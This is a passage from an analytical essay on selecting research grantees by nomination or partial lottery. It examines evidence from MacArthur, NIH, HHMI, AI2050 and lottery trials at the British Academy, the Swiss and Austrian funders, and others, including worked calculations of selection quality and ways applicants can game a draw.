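Fellows published slightly more, but each paper typically drew fewer citations. This doesn't show that the award failed, because people chosen after an unusually good few years will probably do worse in the next few whatever the award does. If fellows' citations before the award were two standard deviations above those of other candidates, and citations in successive periods correlate at 0.7, we would expect them to be only 1.4 standard deviations above afterwards, even with no award. Flat citations could therefore hide a benefit, or even harm, since these scientists were 42 on average and many may have been going to gain citations without the award.

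Fellows may also have used their freedom to study unusual topics, where papers get fewer citations. Comparing winners with similar people who did not win would help separate these explanations. Researchers have done this for other prizes. Nepomuceno and colleagues cite one study in which winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics published less than comparable contenders, and another in which winners of two honours in economics published more and were cited more.

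A bigger problem for a funder choosing between methods is that a before-and-after comparison tests how the award affected the winners, but gives little evidence of whether nominators found better people than an open call would have. Nepomuceno and colleagues also left out 29 fellows with fewer than 100 career citations, about a fifth of those outside the arts and humanities. Some of them may do work that doesn't lead to papers, but this group is also where one would look for unconventional researchers.

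### Whom nominators find

Nomination can reach people who would never apply because they haven't heard of the award or assume they would lose. The MacArthur Foundation favours people who aren't already prominent or well funded, but it also requires a record of significant achievement, so it seldom selects complete beginners.

Nominators are also limited to naming people they know of. Suppose each nominator has a 1 percent chance of having come across Ruta's loop check. If their circles are unconnected, the chance that at least one nominator knows of it is 18 percent with 20 nominators and 95 percent with 300. But if all 300 read the same forums and go to the same conferences, they will mostly know the same people, and the chance could fall almost to 1 percent. Replacing nominators often, as the foundation does, helps only if the new ones know different people. Past nominators help suggest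 new ones, which could easily keep the search within the same circles.

#### The first Pioneer Awards

In 2004, the NIH created the Director's Pioneer Award for unusually innovative scientists, worth $500,000 a year for five years. All nine of the first winners were men. Carnes, Geller and colleagues (2005) asked in *NIH Director’s Pioneer Awards* whether the selection process could have been biased against women. In *Gender Bias in Scientific Review*, Carnes later compared the first three rounds. The table shows how many people reached each stage and what share of them were women.

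| Round | Entrants | Passed first screening | Finalists | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 1,300 (20%) | 240 (13%) | 21 (10%) | 9 (0%) |
| 2005 | 840 (26%) | Not given | 20 (35%) | 13 (46%) |
| 2006 | 469 (26%) | 404 (25%) | 25 (28%) | 13 (31%) |

The 2005 winners follow the count by NIH, which lists six women among 13, whereas Carnes gives six among 14.

The result that drew attention, nine men out of nine, is the weakest evidence of bias in the table. Only two of the 21 finalists were women, so a random draw would have produced nine men 31 percent of the time. The first screening is stronger evidence of bias, because about 12 percent of the women passed it, compared with 20 percent of the men, and chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large with so many people.

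Carnes points to several features of the 2004 process that earlier research suggests would favour men. The call asked for "aggressive risk-taking" and told reviewers to judge potential for leadership, a vague quality that people tend to associate with men. Only 4 of the 64 reviewers were women. Reviewers also probably worked in a hurry, since NIH's conflict-of-interest guidelines for them mention more nominations than it had expected. Some of this explanation rests on small laboratory studies of priming, in which reading certain words is supposed to bring stereotypes to mind, and many such findings have failed to replicate.

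For 2005, NIH removed the language about risk, asked reviewers to look for evidence in past accomplishments, and increased the number of women reviewers to 28 of 64. It encouraged women, earlier-career scientists and people in neglected fields to enter. That January, it announced that candidates would also have to nominate themselves and provide an essay of three to five pages and three referees. Women won 10 of the 26 awards in the next two rounds. If sex had no bearing on who won, the chance that all ten women would win in these rounds and none earlier would be only about 3 percent.

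NIH changed so much at once that nobody can tell whether women did better because of self-nomination or because of another change. Its 2004 rules already let people nominate themselves as well as others. Women's share of entrants rose by only six percentage points, so most of the improvement came from what happened after people entered. Carnes also notes that women received half of MacArthur Fellowships, so secret nomination need not produce a list of men, although the fellowship's many awards in the arts make it a poor comparison with biomedical science.

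#### When the employer chooses

Some funders let universities decide who may compete. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), which employs leading biomedical scientists while they stay at their universities, used to require the university's approval. It tried direct applications in a smaller competition in 2006, then dropped the approval rule for a general competition announced in 2007, to draw candidates from a broader pool. Researchers at more than 200 institutions could apply directly, and 1,070 did. HHMI chose 56 from 31 institutions, seven of which had never had an HHMI investigator, according to Fierce Biotech's *HHMI Selects 56 of the Nation's Top Scientists*.

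This apparent success seems to have faded. In 2013, HHMI chose 27 people from 1,155 applicants, and only one of their 19 institutions was new. Ten of the 27 already held an HHMI award for early-career scientists. In *Howard Hughes Medical Institute to limit eligible universities for Investigator Program*, Montanari (2024) counted HHMI investigators at 59 institutions as of December 2024, with 22 at Stanford and 21 at Berkeley. In 2008, before the 56 joined, HHMI had investigators at 64 institutions.

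Direct applications did not spread the awards across more universities. They may still have broadened the pool within each university by letting people apply whom their deans would have passed over, but the reviewers apparently kept choosing from much the same places. Cory Miller, a neuroscientist quoted by Montanari, claims that the vast majority of appointees had trained in the laboratory of an existing HHMI investigator. In late 2024, scientists who had attended an HHMI meeting reported that it planned to limit its next competition to institutions with no more than one investigator. That limit would have excluded Harvard, Stanford and Princeton, and would have spread the awards much more directly than open applications did.

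When a funder lets universities choose the nominees, it hides part of the competition. If 50 universities nominate two people each and 20 win, the success rate looks like 20 percent. But if ten people compete for nomination at each university, the real rate is 4 percent, and nobody counts the time the other 400 spent on their internal applications. Having two stages also compounds the disadvantage of unusual candidates. Someone with half the normal chance at each stage has a quarter of the normal chance overall, and a university that wants to win has good reason to nominate its safest candidates. Capping nominations per university prevents any one university from dominating the shortlist, but someone with no university post, such as a surveyor, can't enter at all.

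### Lobbying, favours and strategic letters

Nobody can apply for a MacArthur Fellowship, so a friendly nominator can raise a candidate's odds from zero to perhaps one in 80 with a two-page letter. This leaves the process open to gaming, even though its many layers make an award hard to guarantee and the MacArthur Foundation's review describes a fellowship as difficult, if not impossible, for anyone to "orchestrate".

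Secrecy protects nominations less well from nominators' friends than from strangers. Secret ballots discourage vote-buying because the buyer can't check how anyone voted, but a nominator who wants to do a colleague a favour can show them the letter. The foundation asks nominators to keep quiet, but it can't easily tell if they do. Short terms probably do more to prevent such favours, because two professors can't reliably agree to nominate each other's former students if neither knows whether the foundation will invite the other next year.

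Nominators can also exaggerate. Letters from independent experts limit this, although the nominator suggests some of the experts and can choose friendly ones. Unlimited nominations make the problem worse. A funder that allowed each nominator only one or two names would learn more from each name, for the same reason that a golden ticket is more informative than a high score. But it would also miss some of the long shots that nominators might include without a limit, and those may be the people it most wants to find.

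A conflict-of-interest rule that only keeps the interested person from voting is not a sufficient safeguard. Wennerås and Wold (1997), whose study Carnes summarises, examined 114 applications for Swedish medical research fellowships. Committee members could not score applicants with whom they were affiliated, but those applicants still received higher competence scores than others with similar publications. The advantage was about the same as having three extra papers in a journal such as *Nature* or *Science*. Perhaps the other members were being kind to a colleague, or perhaps these applicants had strengths that a publication count missed. Only about 14 applicants had such a connection, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

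### Nomination in AI research

The AI2050 fellowships select AI researchers by closed nomination, so candidates for the early-career and senior awards can't apply. Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, runs the fellowships and has committed $125 million to them over five years. Its *AI & Advanced Computing* describes the early-career awards as support for bold, risky work that is hard to fund in other ways. The American Bazaar reported in 2025 that the first four cohorts contain 99 fellows at 42 institutions in eight countries.

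The fellows have mostly conventional credentials. Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* lists 99 fellows, of whom 94 hold professorships or other university posts and 21 are at MIT or Stanford. The exceptions include Dan Hendrycks and Adam Gleave, but both run AI safety non-profits, the Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI respectively, and any nominator in the field would easily think of them.

Nomination may not be the cause. Schmidt Sciences reserves the senior awards for established leaders and aims the early-career ones at postdoctoral researchers and untenured academics, so Ruta would be ineligible even if a nominator admired her work. The fellows' projects may also be more unusual than their CVs. Judging the nominators would require knowing whom they named and how many of those people would have applied to an open call.

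A referral form is a lighter version of nomination in which anyone can suggest a person, and the fellowship invites that person to apply alongside everyone else. This can reach people who would otherwise have ruled themselves out, without excluding those whom nobody suggested. It doesn't save much reading, since NIH's open nominations brought in 1,300 names. It can also give insiders an advantage if reviewers see who made the referral. References from AI safety organisations did not measurably improve predictions of how MATS fellows would perform, so a funder would do well to use referrals to find people but hide the referrals from reviewers.

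#### When everyone knows everyone

Secrecy works for the MacArthur Fellowship partly because its nominators could be almost anyone. Suppose 300 of 100,000 plausible experts are nominators. A candidate who cultivates ten of those experts has about a 3 percent chance of reaching a nominator. Now suppose an alignment funder picks 30 nominators from the 150 most senior people in the field. A candidate who cultivates ten of those 150 has about a 90 percent chance of reaching at least one nominator. The candidate doesn't need to know who the nominators are, and may be able to meet enough senior people just by attending the right conferences.

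The small number of experts also weakens the other defences. Candidates could often guess who wrote about them, so outside experts may hold back their criticism. A programme that rotates its experts soon runs out of new ones. A strict conflict rule would disqualify many of the people who know a candidate's work best, because they have worked with the candidate or may want to hire them.

An alignment funder can enlarge its group of nominators by inviting people from neighbouring fields, such as mathematics, computer security and statistics, or people who teach introductory courses and see promising students early. These nominators would be harder to lobby and would know different people. They would also be worse at judging unusual ideas about alignment, but they only need to notice people worth a closer look, whom specialists can then assess.

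The funder could also keep nominators' names and choices secret for a year or two, then publish them. Nobody could lobby nominators during their terms, and a professor who nominated only former students would have to expect colleagues to notice. Publication would probably make nominators more cautious, and they may avoid people who could embarrass them. To limit that, the funder could publish only the successful nominations and keep the experts' letters secret.

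## How a partial lottery works

Nomination changes who gets considered, but a committee still makes the final choice. A partial lottery keeps the open call and assigns some of the awards at random.

### The case for drawing lots

Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, proposed a partial lottery for the NIH. Reviewers would separate the applications that deserve money from those that don't, and a computer would draw the winners from the deserving group. If the NIH could afford 10 percent of applications, the draw would include roughly the best 20 to 30 percent. The proposal rests on evidence that reviewers can recognise weak applications but can't reliably rank good ones. If so, ranking the good ones takes effort without improving the choice, and winners are chosen by reviewers' prejudices. Prejudice does more harm when the success rate is low, because one hostile reviewer is then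 often enough to get an application rejected.

A partial lottery would mostly save researchers' time. Panels wouldn't have to meet to argue over rankings, and they would write critiques only for the applications they turned down. Fang and Casadevall also cite the NIH review centre's annual cost of $110 million, but that is only about 0.4 percent of the agency's $30 billion budget.

*Reply to “Funding by Lottery”* (Casadevall and Fang, 2016) calls bias perhaps the best argument for a lottery. A draw reduces the effect of bias, but the same reviewers still decide who enters. Suppose they mark one small group of applicants down by half a standard deviation. If the funder takes the top 10 percent by score, a member of that group has a 3.7 percent chance of being funded instead of 10 percent. If the funder draws the same number of winners from the top 30 percent, the chance rises to 5.1 percent,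 still about half of what it would be without the bias.

Lotteries might also help unfamiliar ideas get funded. *Mavericks and Lotteries* (Avin, 2018) reviews how several academic fields independently proposed funding research by lottery, and describes three schemes in New Zealand and Germany that adopted the idea to encourage novel work. *Funding Science by Lottery* (2015) argues that a research project's value changes over time, while reviewers favour what they already know. Some randomness can counteract this bias, so choosing projects partly by chance need not lower the value of the research funded.

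### Even weak information beats chance

Even a weak ranking can select better than a lottery. In Wang's study of rejected conference papers, ranking by average score beat a lottery. The advantage was largest, at 10.7 citation percentile points, when the number of extra places was smallest, equal to 1 percent of the papers accepted. Wang's lottery included every rejected paper, even the worst, so a funder that draws only among good applications loses less by using a lottery.

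In *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025) prove a general version of the objection. If a funder trusts a statistical model of how scores relate to quality, then some non-random selection is at least as good as any lottery. This is because a lottery's expected result is an average of the results of the selections it might produce, and an average can't be higher than the best of those results.

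So noisy scores alone don't justify a draw. But the theorem is only about the quality of what the funder selects. It leaves out the time spent on ranking, the effects on how people apply, and the possibility that the funder distrusts its model. A good argument for a lottery has to rest on one of these three.

### Where to put the draw

The simplest design is a draw among all applications above a threshold, so an outstanding proposal has the same chance as one that barely passed. Goldberg and colleagues list the European Research Council, the British Academy and the Volkswagen Foundation among the funders that use it. Fang and Casadevall would also let losing applications enter the next draw, four months later, without rewriting. This saves work but creates no extra awards. If 30 new proposals enter each time and 10 win, the pool grows from 30 to 50 to 70 over the first three draws, and each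 one's chance of winning falls from 33 to 20 to 14 percent. A funder would need to limit how long an entry stays valid.

A much smaller change is to rank proposals as usual and draw lots only for ties at the funding line. This does little for ideas that reviewers disagree about. Ruta's loop check averaged 6.50 and its rival 6.75, so the loop check would lose without going to a draw, even though one more point from one of its four reviewers would have tied them.

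An intermediate design has three tiers. The funder pays for the best applications outright, rejects the weakest, and chooses by lottery among those in the middle.

The draw can also come before review, so that reviewers choose only among the applicants drawn. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, a study of a German scheme, points out that the funder then controls how many reviews it needs by deciding how many applicants to draw.

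The table shows how much quality each design loses when a funder can support 10 percent of applicants. It gives the winners' average quality in standard deviations above the average of the whole pool, under the same assumptions as the earlier formula for the value of better judging.

| Design | Review validity 0.2 | Review validity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fund the top 10% by score | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| Fund the top 5%, then draw the rest from the next 10% | 0.34 | 0.84 |
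| Draw among the top 20% | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Draw half the applicants, then fund the top 20% of those | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Draw among the top 30% | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| Draw among everyone | 0 | 0 |

A narrow draw in the middle of the ranking loses almost none of the benefit of review, so it is worth having if it saves even a little argument. Fang and Casadevall are right about that part of the ranking. A draw among the top 30 percent loses a third of that benefit, which is a lot if the scores already exist. But unfamiliar ideas need the wide draw, because reviewers who dislike them will not score them close to the funding line. A wide draw makes sense only for a funder that thinks its reviewers' scores are misleading about the kind of work it wants.

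A funder can hold the draw before review instead of after it. Choosing half the applicants at random and then funding the top fifth of them gives the same average quality as reviewing everyone and drawing among the top fifth, with half the reading. The funder could use the saved time to give each remaining application twice as many reviewers. If that means four reviewers instead of two, and reviewers' scores correlate at 0.2, the 0.28 in the table rises to 0.34, which is nearly as good as ranking everybody.

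A partial lottery can also save applicants time if the funder holds the draw before they write full proposals. This partly answers Roumbanis, who favours a pure lottery and argues that a partial one can't reduce the enormous waste of time or neutralise experts' biases. A pure lottery would save the most time, but *Blind Luck* (Impact of Social Sciences Blog, 2019) concedes that it takes no account of obvious differences in quality that an experienced reviewer could spot.

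### Using uncertainty to decide who enters

A design with three tiers needs a rule for who belongs in the middle. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, base it on how uncertain each proposal's rank is. Their model treats every score as a sum:

score = overall average + quality of the proposal + leniency of the reviewer + noise

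Fitting this to all the scores corrects for harsh and generous reviewers. It also gives the probability that any one proposal is better than any other, which leads to an expected rank:

expected rank = 1 + the sum, over all rivals, of the probability that the rival is better

A proposal whose three rivals have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 of being better has an expected rank of 2.8.

If there is money for seven proposals, the seventh-best expected rank becomes the provisional funding line. The model also gives each proposal an interval that contains its true rank with 50 percent probability. The funder supports proposals whose whole interval is better than the line and rejects those whose whole interval is worse. Proposals whose interval includes the line enter the draw, unless there is enough money for all of them.

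Heyard and colleagues tried this on fellowship applications from February 2020. The medicine panel had 14 proposals to discuss and money for seven. The method would have funded five, rejected five and drawn two winners from the remaining four. Three of the other four panels needed no draw. Across the five panels, chance would have decided 4 of 32 awards.

The draws were small because Heyard and colleagues chose narrow intervals, which they describe as a political choice. *Funding by Lottery* (Barnett, 2016) suggests that few funders had adopted lotteries because agency staff and politicians find them unpalatable. But a 50 percent interval leaves about a 25 percent chance on each side, so a proposal funded without entering the draw could still have nearly a 25 percent chance, by the model's estimate, of belonging below the funding line.

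The theorem applies to this method because the method relies on a full statistical model. A funder that believes the model would do at least as well by using it to choose among the borderline proposals too, instead of drawing lots. Heyard and colleagues' better argument is that a draw replaces long discussions of borderline proposals, in which bias has more opportunity to affect decisions. This benefit appears only if panels stop having those discussions.

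### Never passing over a clearly better proposal

Goldberg and colleagues' own method, MERIT, is for funders that don't trust any model of their scores. It needs only an interval of plausible quality for each proposal, such as the range from its lowest to its highest score. If one proposal's interval lies entirely above another's, the first is clearly better. If the intervals overlap, MERIT treats the order as unknown and assigns no probability to either order.

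MERIT then sets each proposal's chance of funding to get the best result in the worst case. The worst case is the ranking, among all those consistent with the intervals, under which the funder should expect to pick the fewest of the truly best proposals. With one award and two proposals whose intervals overlap, each gets a 50 percent chance, because either one could be the worse proposal and picking it outright would then be a certain mistake.

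MERIT's last step ensures that a proposal never loses to a clearly worse one. Suppose the calculation has given one proposal a 70 percent chance of winning and a clearly worse one 40 percent. MERIT moves 30 points from the worse proposal to the better one, so the better one has a 100 percent chance and the worse one 10 percent. The worse one can still win, but only alongside the better one. MERIT repeats this for every such pair until the better proposal is certain to win or the worse one is certain to lose. A draw among all proposals above a threshold lacks this protection, because a proposal scoring between 5 and 6 can win while one scoring between 8 and 9 loses.

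MERIT is designed for the worst case, which is rather pessimistic. A funder that thinks one proposal has a 60 percent chance of being the better one should choose it, but MERIT doesn't take that estimate into account. When Goldberg and colleagues simulated reviews with a model like the Swiss one, MERIT picked about as many of the best proposals as the Swiss method did. In practice the two can be very similar. Of 353 real Swiss applications, the Swiss method would have put 13 in the draw and MERIT 12.

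The choice of interval affects which proposals enter the draw. Ruta's scores of 10, 6, 5 and 5 span 5 to 10, which overlaps her rival's range of 6 to 7, so her proposal, which would have lost on its average, gets an even chance. But a proposal with scores of 10, 3, 3 and 3 would overlap too, so any reviewer could put a friend's proposal into the draw by giving it a 10. Goldberg and colleagues also use intervals that show how far the average moves when they leave out one reviewer at a time. These run from 5.3 to 7.0 for Ruta and from 6.7 to 7.0 for her rival, so Ruta still enters the draw. The proposal with three 3s doesn't, because its interval reaches only 5.3.

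Both methods have a flaw in that a larger budget can reduce an applicant's chance of funding. In a reconstruction of the Swiss method on the 2020 data, some proposals' chances fell from 75 to 52 percent when the number of awards rose from 89 to 90. The extra award moved the funding line, which brought more proposals into the draw.

### Chances that rise with the score

In designs with tiers, a small change in one score can also sharply change a proposal's chance of funding. Suppose a funder has one award left and draws between two proposals. If one more point from a reviewer adds a third proposal to the draw, its chance rises from zero to one third, and the chances of the other two fall from one half to one third. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, searched three sets of real reviews for the one-point change with the largest effect,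 at an acceptance rate of 10 percent. That change moved a candidate's chance by 0.31 to 0.47 under MERIT and by 0.53 to 0.92 under the Swiss selection rule. These are worst cases. An ordinary funding line is worse, since one point there can move a chance from 0 to 1, but a lottery is supposed to make such small differences matter less.

Their alternative, the Clipped Linear Lottery, works as follows:

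1. Give each proposal a score between 0 and 1, such as its average review.
2. Multiply every score by a slope, which the funder chooses.
3. Add the same shift to every result. The right shift is the one that makes the chances in the next step sum to the number of awards.
4. Change anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. The results are the chances of winning.
5. Draw the winners using those chances.

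With four proposals, two awards and a slope of 2, the shift is −0.6:

| Score | After multiplying by 2 | After the shift | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1 |

Separate draws for each proposal could produce too many winners or too few. One solution is to lay the chances end to end along a line. The second proposal covers 0 to 0.2, the third 0.2 to 1, and the fourth 1 to 2. The funder picks a random number between 0 and 1 and selects the proposals whose ranges contain that number and that number plus 1. The fourth proposal always wins, along with either the second or the third.

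If one of four reviewers raises their score for the second proposal, lifting its average from 0.40 to 0.45, its chance rises from 20 to 25 percent and the third proposal's falls from 80 to 75. A small change in score causes only a small change in the chances. The loss in quality is also small here, since the winners' scores sum to 1.54 on average, compared with 1.60 if the funder had taken the top two. A larger budget never lowers any proposal's chance.

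The slope sets how much the scores count. A slope of zero gives every proposal the same chance, and a very steep one amounts to funding the top scores. With a slope of 2, if two proposals in the draw score 0.1 apart, their chances differ by only 20 percentage points. That is too gentle for many real competitions, where average scores cluster (mostly around 0.5 to 0.6 in the conference data). A steeper slope separates proposals better but lets each review change the chances more. Goldberg and colleagues prove that, for a given limit on how much one review can change the chances, no other rule can do much better on worst-case quality.

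This lottery uses weak information, which partly meets the objection that a draw throws it away. But it can't also guarantee that a clearly better proposal always beats a worse one unless "clearly better" means a large enough gap in scores, more than 0.5 with a slope of 2. If the funder insists that one of two proposals with nearly equal scores is clearly better, a tiny change can reverse their order, and one of them must then go from certain success to certain failure. The funder has to choose between occasionally funding a worse proposal over a clearly better one and letting tiny differences in score decide the outcome.

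### Gaming a draw

Sending several applications helps a researcher more in a lottery than in a ranking. A researcher's third-best idea would rarely win a ranking if their best one had lost, but in an equal draw both have the same chance. If each entry has a one in three chance, three entries give about a 70 percent chance of at least one award. Fang and Casadevall would allow each researcher one application per draw. Colleagues could still submit versions of the same project under different names, so the funder should also ask applicants to declare overlapping proposals and enter each overlapping group in the draw as a single ticket.

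A related trick is to split a project into several proposals. If every proposal has a one in three chance, splitting a £300,000 project into three £100,000 parts keeps the average award at £100,000 but cuts the chance of getting nothing from 67 to 30 percent. This does no harm if each part is useful by itself. If the parts depend on one another, the funder may pay for a third of an experiment, so reviewers should judge each part as though it were the only one to win. Applicants also have good reason to ask for more money when a £1 million proposal has the same chance as a £50,000 one. Separate draws for small and large grants would help, as would having reviewers trim budgets before the draw.

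An equal draw also rewards applicants only for clearing the threshold. Gross and Bergstrom favour lotteries because this discourages polishing, but it also means applicants gain nothing by turning an adequate plan into an excellent one. Adequate proposals can also reduce the chances of better ones. With 10 awards and 30 proposals in the draw, each proposal has a 33 percent chance. If 60 more clear a fixed standard, the chance falls to 11 percent for every proposal, including the best. The funder can prevent this by limiting the pool to two or three times the number of awards. Applicants have a reason to improve an adequate plan if the funder selects the best proposals outright or lets chances rise with scores.

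Sharp cutoffs also tempt reviewers to inflate scores, because a friendly reviewer needs to add only enough points to get a proposal over the threshold. Keeping the threshold secret until all the scores are in makes this harder, and a sloped lottery, in which the odds rise gradually with the score, makes it less rewarding.

If the draw comes before review and entry requires only a name and an email address, people with no serious plan will enter. Limiting each verified person to one ticket would stop the worst of this. The funder could also bar from the next draw anyone who wins a place and then submits nothing.

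Finally, the funder itself could cheat by repeating a draw until it liked the result. To prevent this, it can hold the draw in public, as the Swiss foundation does by drawing pieces of paper from a glass jar. A funder that prefers a computer can publish the entries and their chances in advance, then use a random number it doesn't control, such as the result of a national lottery on a date it has already announced.

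## What happened when funders drew lots

Most funders that have tried partial lotteries have used them for small grants. The results are easy to misread because a draw can change who applies, whom the funder chooses from the same applicants, and what the winners go on to do. If more women win after a funder starts drawing lots, the draw may have removed a bias against them, or more women may have applied.

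A funder can test whether a draw changes who applies by comparing the scheme with similar ones that kept their old rules. Testing whether it changes who gets chosen requires knowing whom the panel would have picked from the same applicants. The effect of winning is the easiest to measure in principle, because the winners and losers of a fair draw differ only by chance.

### Who applies

The best evidence on how lotteries affect applications comes from the British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences. In 2022 it began drawing lots for its Small Research Grants, worth up to £10,000. Its fellows check whether each application meets a quality threshold, and a draw decides among those that pass. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (*Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, 2025) compared applications to these grants with applications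 to the academy's postdoctoral and mid-career fellowships, before and after the switch, to remove trends common to all three schemes. They found that the switch added about 500 applicants a year. Numbers rose in every demographic group and at all kinds of university, and rose disproportionately among Asian and British Asian researchers.

This is fairly good causal evidence that the new process attracted people, if the small grants would otherwise have followed the same trend as the fellowships. It doesn't show that the draw itself attracted them, because the academy also intended the new process to take applicants less time. Ken Emond, who works at the academy and co-wrote the study, thinks the trial interested people who had "self-disqualified themselves in the past", according to SmartyGrants' *Grants go random to beat bias*.

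More applicants from a group will usually mean more winners from it, even if the funder chooses as before. The table roughly separates this effect from changes in how the funder chooses by dividing each group's share of awards by its share of applications. A ratio of 1 means the group won in proportion to its applications. The first two rows use figures from the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). The third covers the first four rounds and comes from Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars*.

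| Group | Share of applications, before and after | Share of awards, before and after | Ratio, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian or Asian British | 13% → 19% | 11% → 17% | 0.85 → 0.89 |
| Black or Black British | 3% → 4% | 2% → 3% | 0.67 → 0.75 |
| All non-white researchers | 25% → 35% | 19% → 34% | 0.76 → 0.97 |

If the ratio for Asian researchers had stayed at 0.85, their share of awards would still have risen to about 16 percent, so roughly five of the six extra points came from the change in who applied. For all non-white researchers, applications explain only about half of the rise. The academy may also have started choosing more evenly, but it's unclear by how much, because the rows cover different periods and rounding matters a lot when the percentages are this small.

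The trial also gave assessors more applications to read, although one of its aims was to reduce their burden. Applications rose from about 600 a round to more than 1,100. At those numbers, the academy saves reading time only if checking an application against the threshold takes less than about 55 percent as long as the old review did.

#### Did applicants behave differently?

Other schemes give less reason to think that a draw changes how people apply. The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) has run 1000 Ideas since 2019 to support risky, early-stage basic research. Two members of its board score each anonymous proposal, and an international jury then reviews the most promising ones. The jury recommends some for immediate funding and declares others worthy of funding. The board then picks about the same number of winners from the second group by lot. By 2025, 107 of 1,135 applications had won grants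 of up to about €190,000 for two years.

For *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF’s 1000 Ideas program*, Vingre, Machado and colleagues (2026) surveyed the applicants. Only 60 percent of winners and 48 percent of the others said they had known about the draw when they applied, so it can't have attracted most of them. The call's stated purpose probably attracted them instead. Nearly nine in ten in both groups said seed money for a high-risk idea was a major reason for applying, and almost half said the call had prompted an entirely new idea.

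The Health Research Council of New Zealand draws lots for its Explorer Grants. In a survey of applicants by Liu and colleagues (2020), cited by Vingre and colleagues, 69 percent said the lottery hadn't changed their approach to the application, and 75 percent said it hadn't changed how long they spent on it. These answers fit poorly with Gross and Bergstrom's contest model, which predicts that applicants will polish their proposals less when chance plays a larger part in selection. But applicants might need several rounds to learn that the extra polish is no longer worth the effort, and people are not always good at reporting why they worked as hard as they did.

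Surveys of applicants also leave out anyone whom the draw put off entirely. *Sceptics and champions* (Davies and Ingram, 2025) describes a small trial at the University of Leeds, where 3 of the 12 applicants who answered a questionnaire said the draw had made them less inclined to apply. One almost did not apply. A draw could therefore attract people who expect panels to reject them and deter those who usually expect to do well. A funder looking for outsiders might accept this, but it should check whether it is losing the strong applicants.

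### Whom funders choose

On average, the winners of a fair draw have the same mix of sexes, ethnicities and universities as the people who entered it. The draw does not remove any bias in deciding who enters, and the mix in a single draw can differ a good deal from the average.

The UK's Natural Environment Research Council used a partial lottery in a scheme called Pushing the Frontiers. UKRI (2025) compared its awards with those of the schemes it replaced, and found signs of bias in both the old and new schemes against women, disabled researchers and people from ethnic groups other than white. The new scheme seemed less biased, but the difference was small and depended heavily on who happened to win the draw, so another draw from the same applications might have led to a different conclusion.

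The Volkswagen Foundation's Experiment! programme had the same problem of small numbers. The foundation hid applicants' names, had a jury choose 15 to 20 projects from a pool of just over 100, and drew the same number at random from that pool. It wanted the draw to help subjects that a jury of about ten people couldn't cover, because some niche applications had no strong advocate among the reviewers. After the draw began in 2017, junior researchers received a larger share of grants, and women's share rose slightly to about a fifth, according to Times Higher Education's *German funder sees early success in grant-by-lottery trial*.

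Neither change is good evidence about the draw. If 17 people win a draw in which one entrant in five is a woman, between one and six of the winners will be women in about 94 percent of draws. A small rise over a few years could easily be due to luck or a change in who applied.

#### Drawing lots before review

A German foundation that funds innovation in university teaching held a lottery before peer review. Applicants sent a description of at most 1,500 characters. The foundation checked their eligibility, drew 500 of them by lot, and invited those 500 to write full proposals for review. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, by Finn Luebber and colleagues, compares this procedure with the foundation's earlier one.

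Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process 'improves women's success rates'* (2025) reports that the number of women applying rose by 10 percent and the number of funded projects led by women rose by 23 percent. The article says a woman's chance of success rose by almost a quarter, but if both figures are counts, it rose by only about 12 percent (1.23 divided by 1.10 is about 1.12). The draw itself couldn't have favoured women, so either those who entered were stronger candidates than before, or the reviewers treated them better, or other things changed between the two rounds.

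Luebber and colleagues also estimate that the new procedure cost 68 percent less, counting the working time of applicants, reviewers and the foundation's staff. This estimate is more convincing, because people who lose the draw never write a full proposal. Luebber gives 40-page applications with a 2 percent success rate as an example of competition that discourages people with little time. Some of the saving came from the short first stage, which a funder could use without a draw if it had enough people to read the short descriptions.

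The draw that saves this work also lowers the average quality of the winners. Sören Krach, another of the study's authors, uses the example of 5,000 applicants. Suppose the funder makes 100 awards. If it reviewed everyone and chose the best 2 percent by score, the winners would be 0.48 standard deviations better than the average applicant at a review validity of 0.2. If it drew 500 applicants at random, reviewed them and chose the best 20 percent, the winners would be 0.28 better. The draw gives up about two fifths of the benefit of review. That may be worthwhile if it spares reviewers 4,500 more proposals of 40 pages each, but it would not be for a short form that takes them ten minutes.

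#### Did the Austrian lottery favour novelty?

Vingre and colleagues conclude that the draw in 1000 Ideas made funding depend less on applicants' past citations and more on the novelty of their earlier work. They estimated how an applicant's chance of funding changed when a measure of their past papers was one standard deviation higher, separately for proposals inside and outside the draw.

| Measure of the applicant's past papers | Change in chance of funding outside the draw | Change in chance of funding inside the draw |
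|---|---|---|
| Citations, adjusted for field | −0.2 points | −15.8 points |
| Interdisciplinarity | −2.0 points | +10.5 points |
| Disruption (drawing later citations away from the work it builds on) | −0.4 points | +52.6 points |

In a fair draw, an applicant's past can't change their odds, so all the numbers in the last column should be close to zero. They aren't, so they must reflect luck or a problem with the data. The estimate for disruption is so imprecise that its 95 percent interval extends beyond 100 percentage points, which is impossible for a change in probability. Vingre and colleagues call these results only indicative because few proposals entered the draw.

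The way Vingre and colleagues prepared the data may have contributed. Applicants who lost the draw could enter the next call, but the data included only the first successful application from anyone who eventually won. Someone who lost one draw and won the next would therefore count only as a winner. If researchers with interdisciplinary records were more likely to try again, they would seem to have better luck.

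The column for proposals outside the draw also counts against the claim. It shows almost no relationship between past citations and success, so the lottery had no reliance on citations to reduce. Anonymous review more likely explains this, because the jury couldn't see whose work it was reading. Anonymity wasn't perfect, since board members belong to the same small research community as the applicants. One reviewer admitted guessing who was behind two proposals, one correctly and one wrongly.

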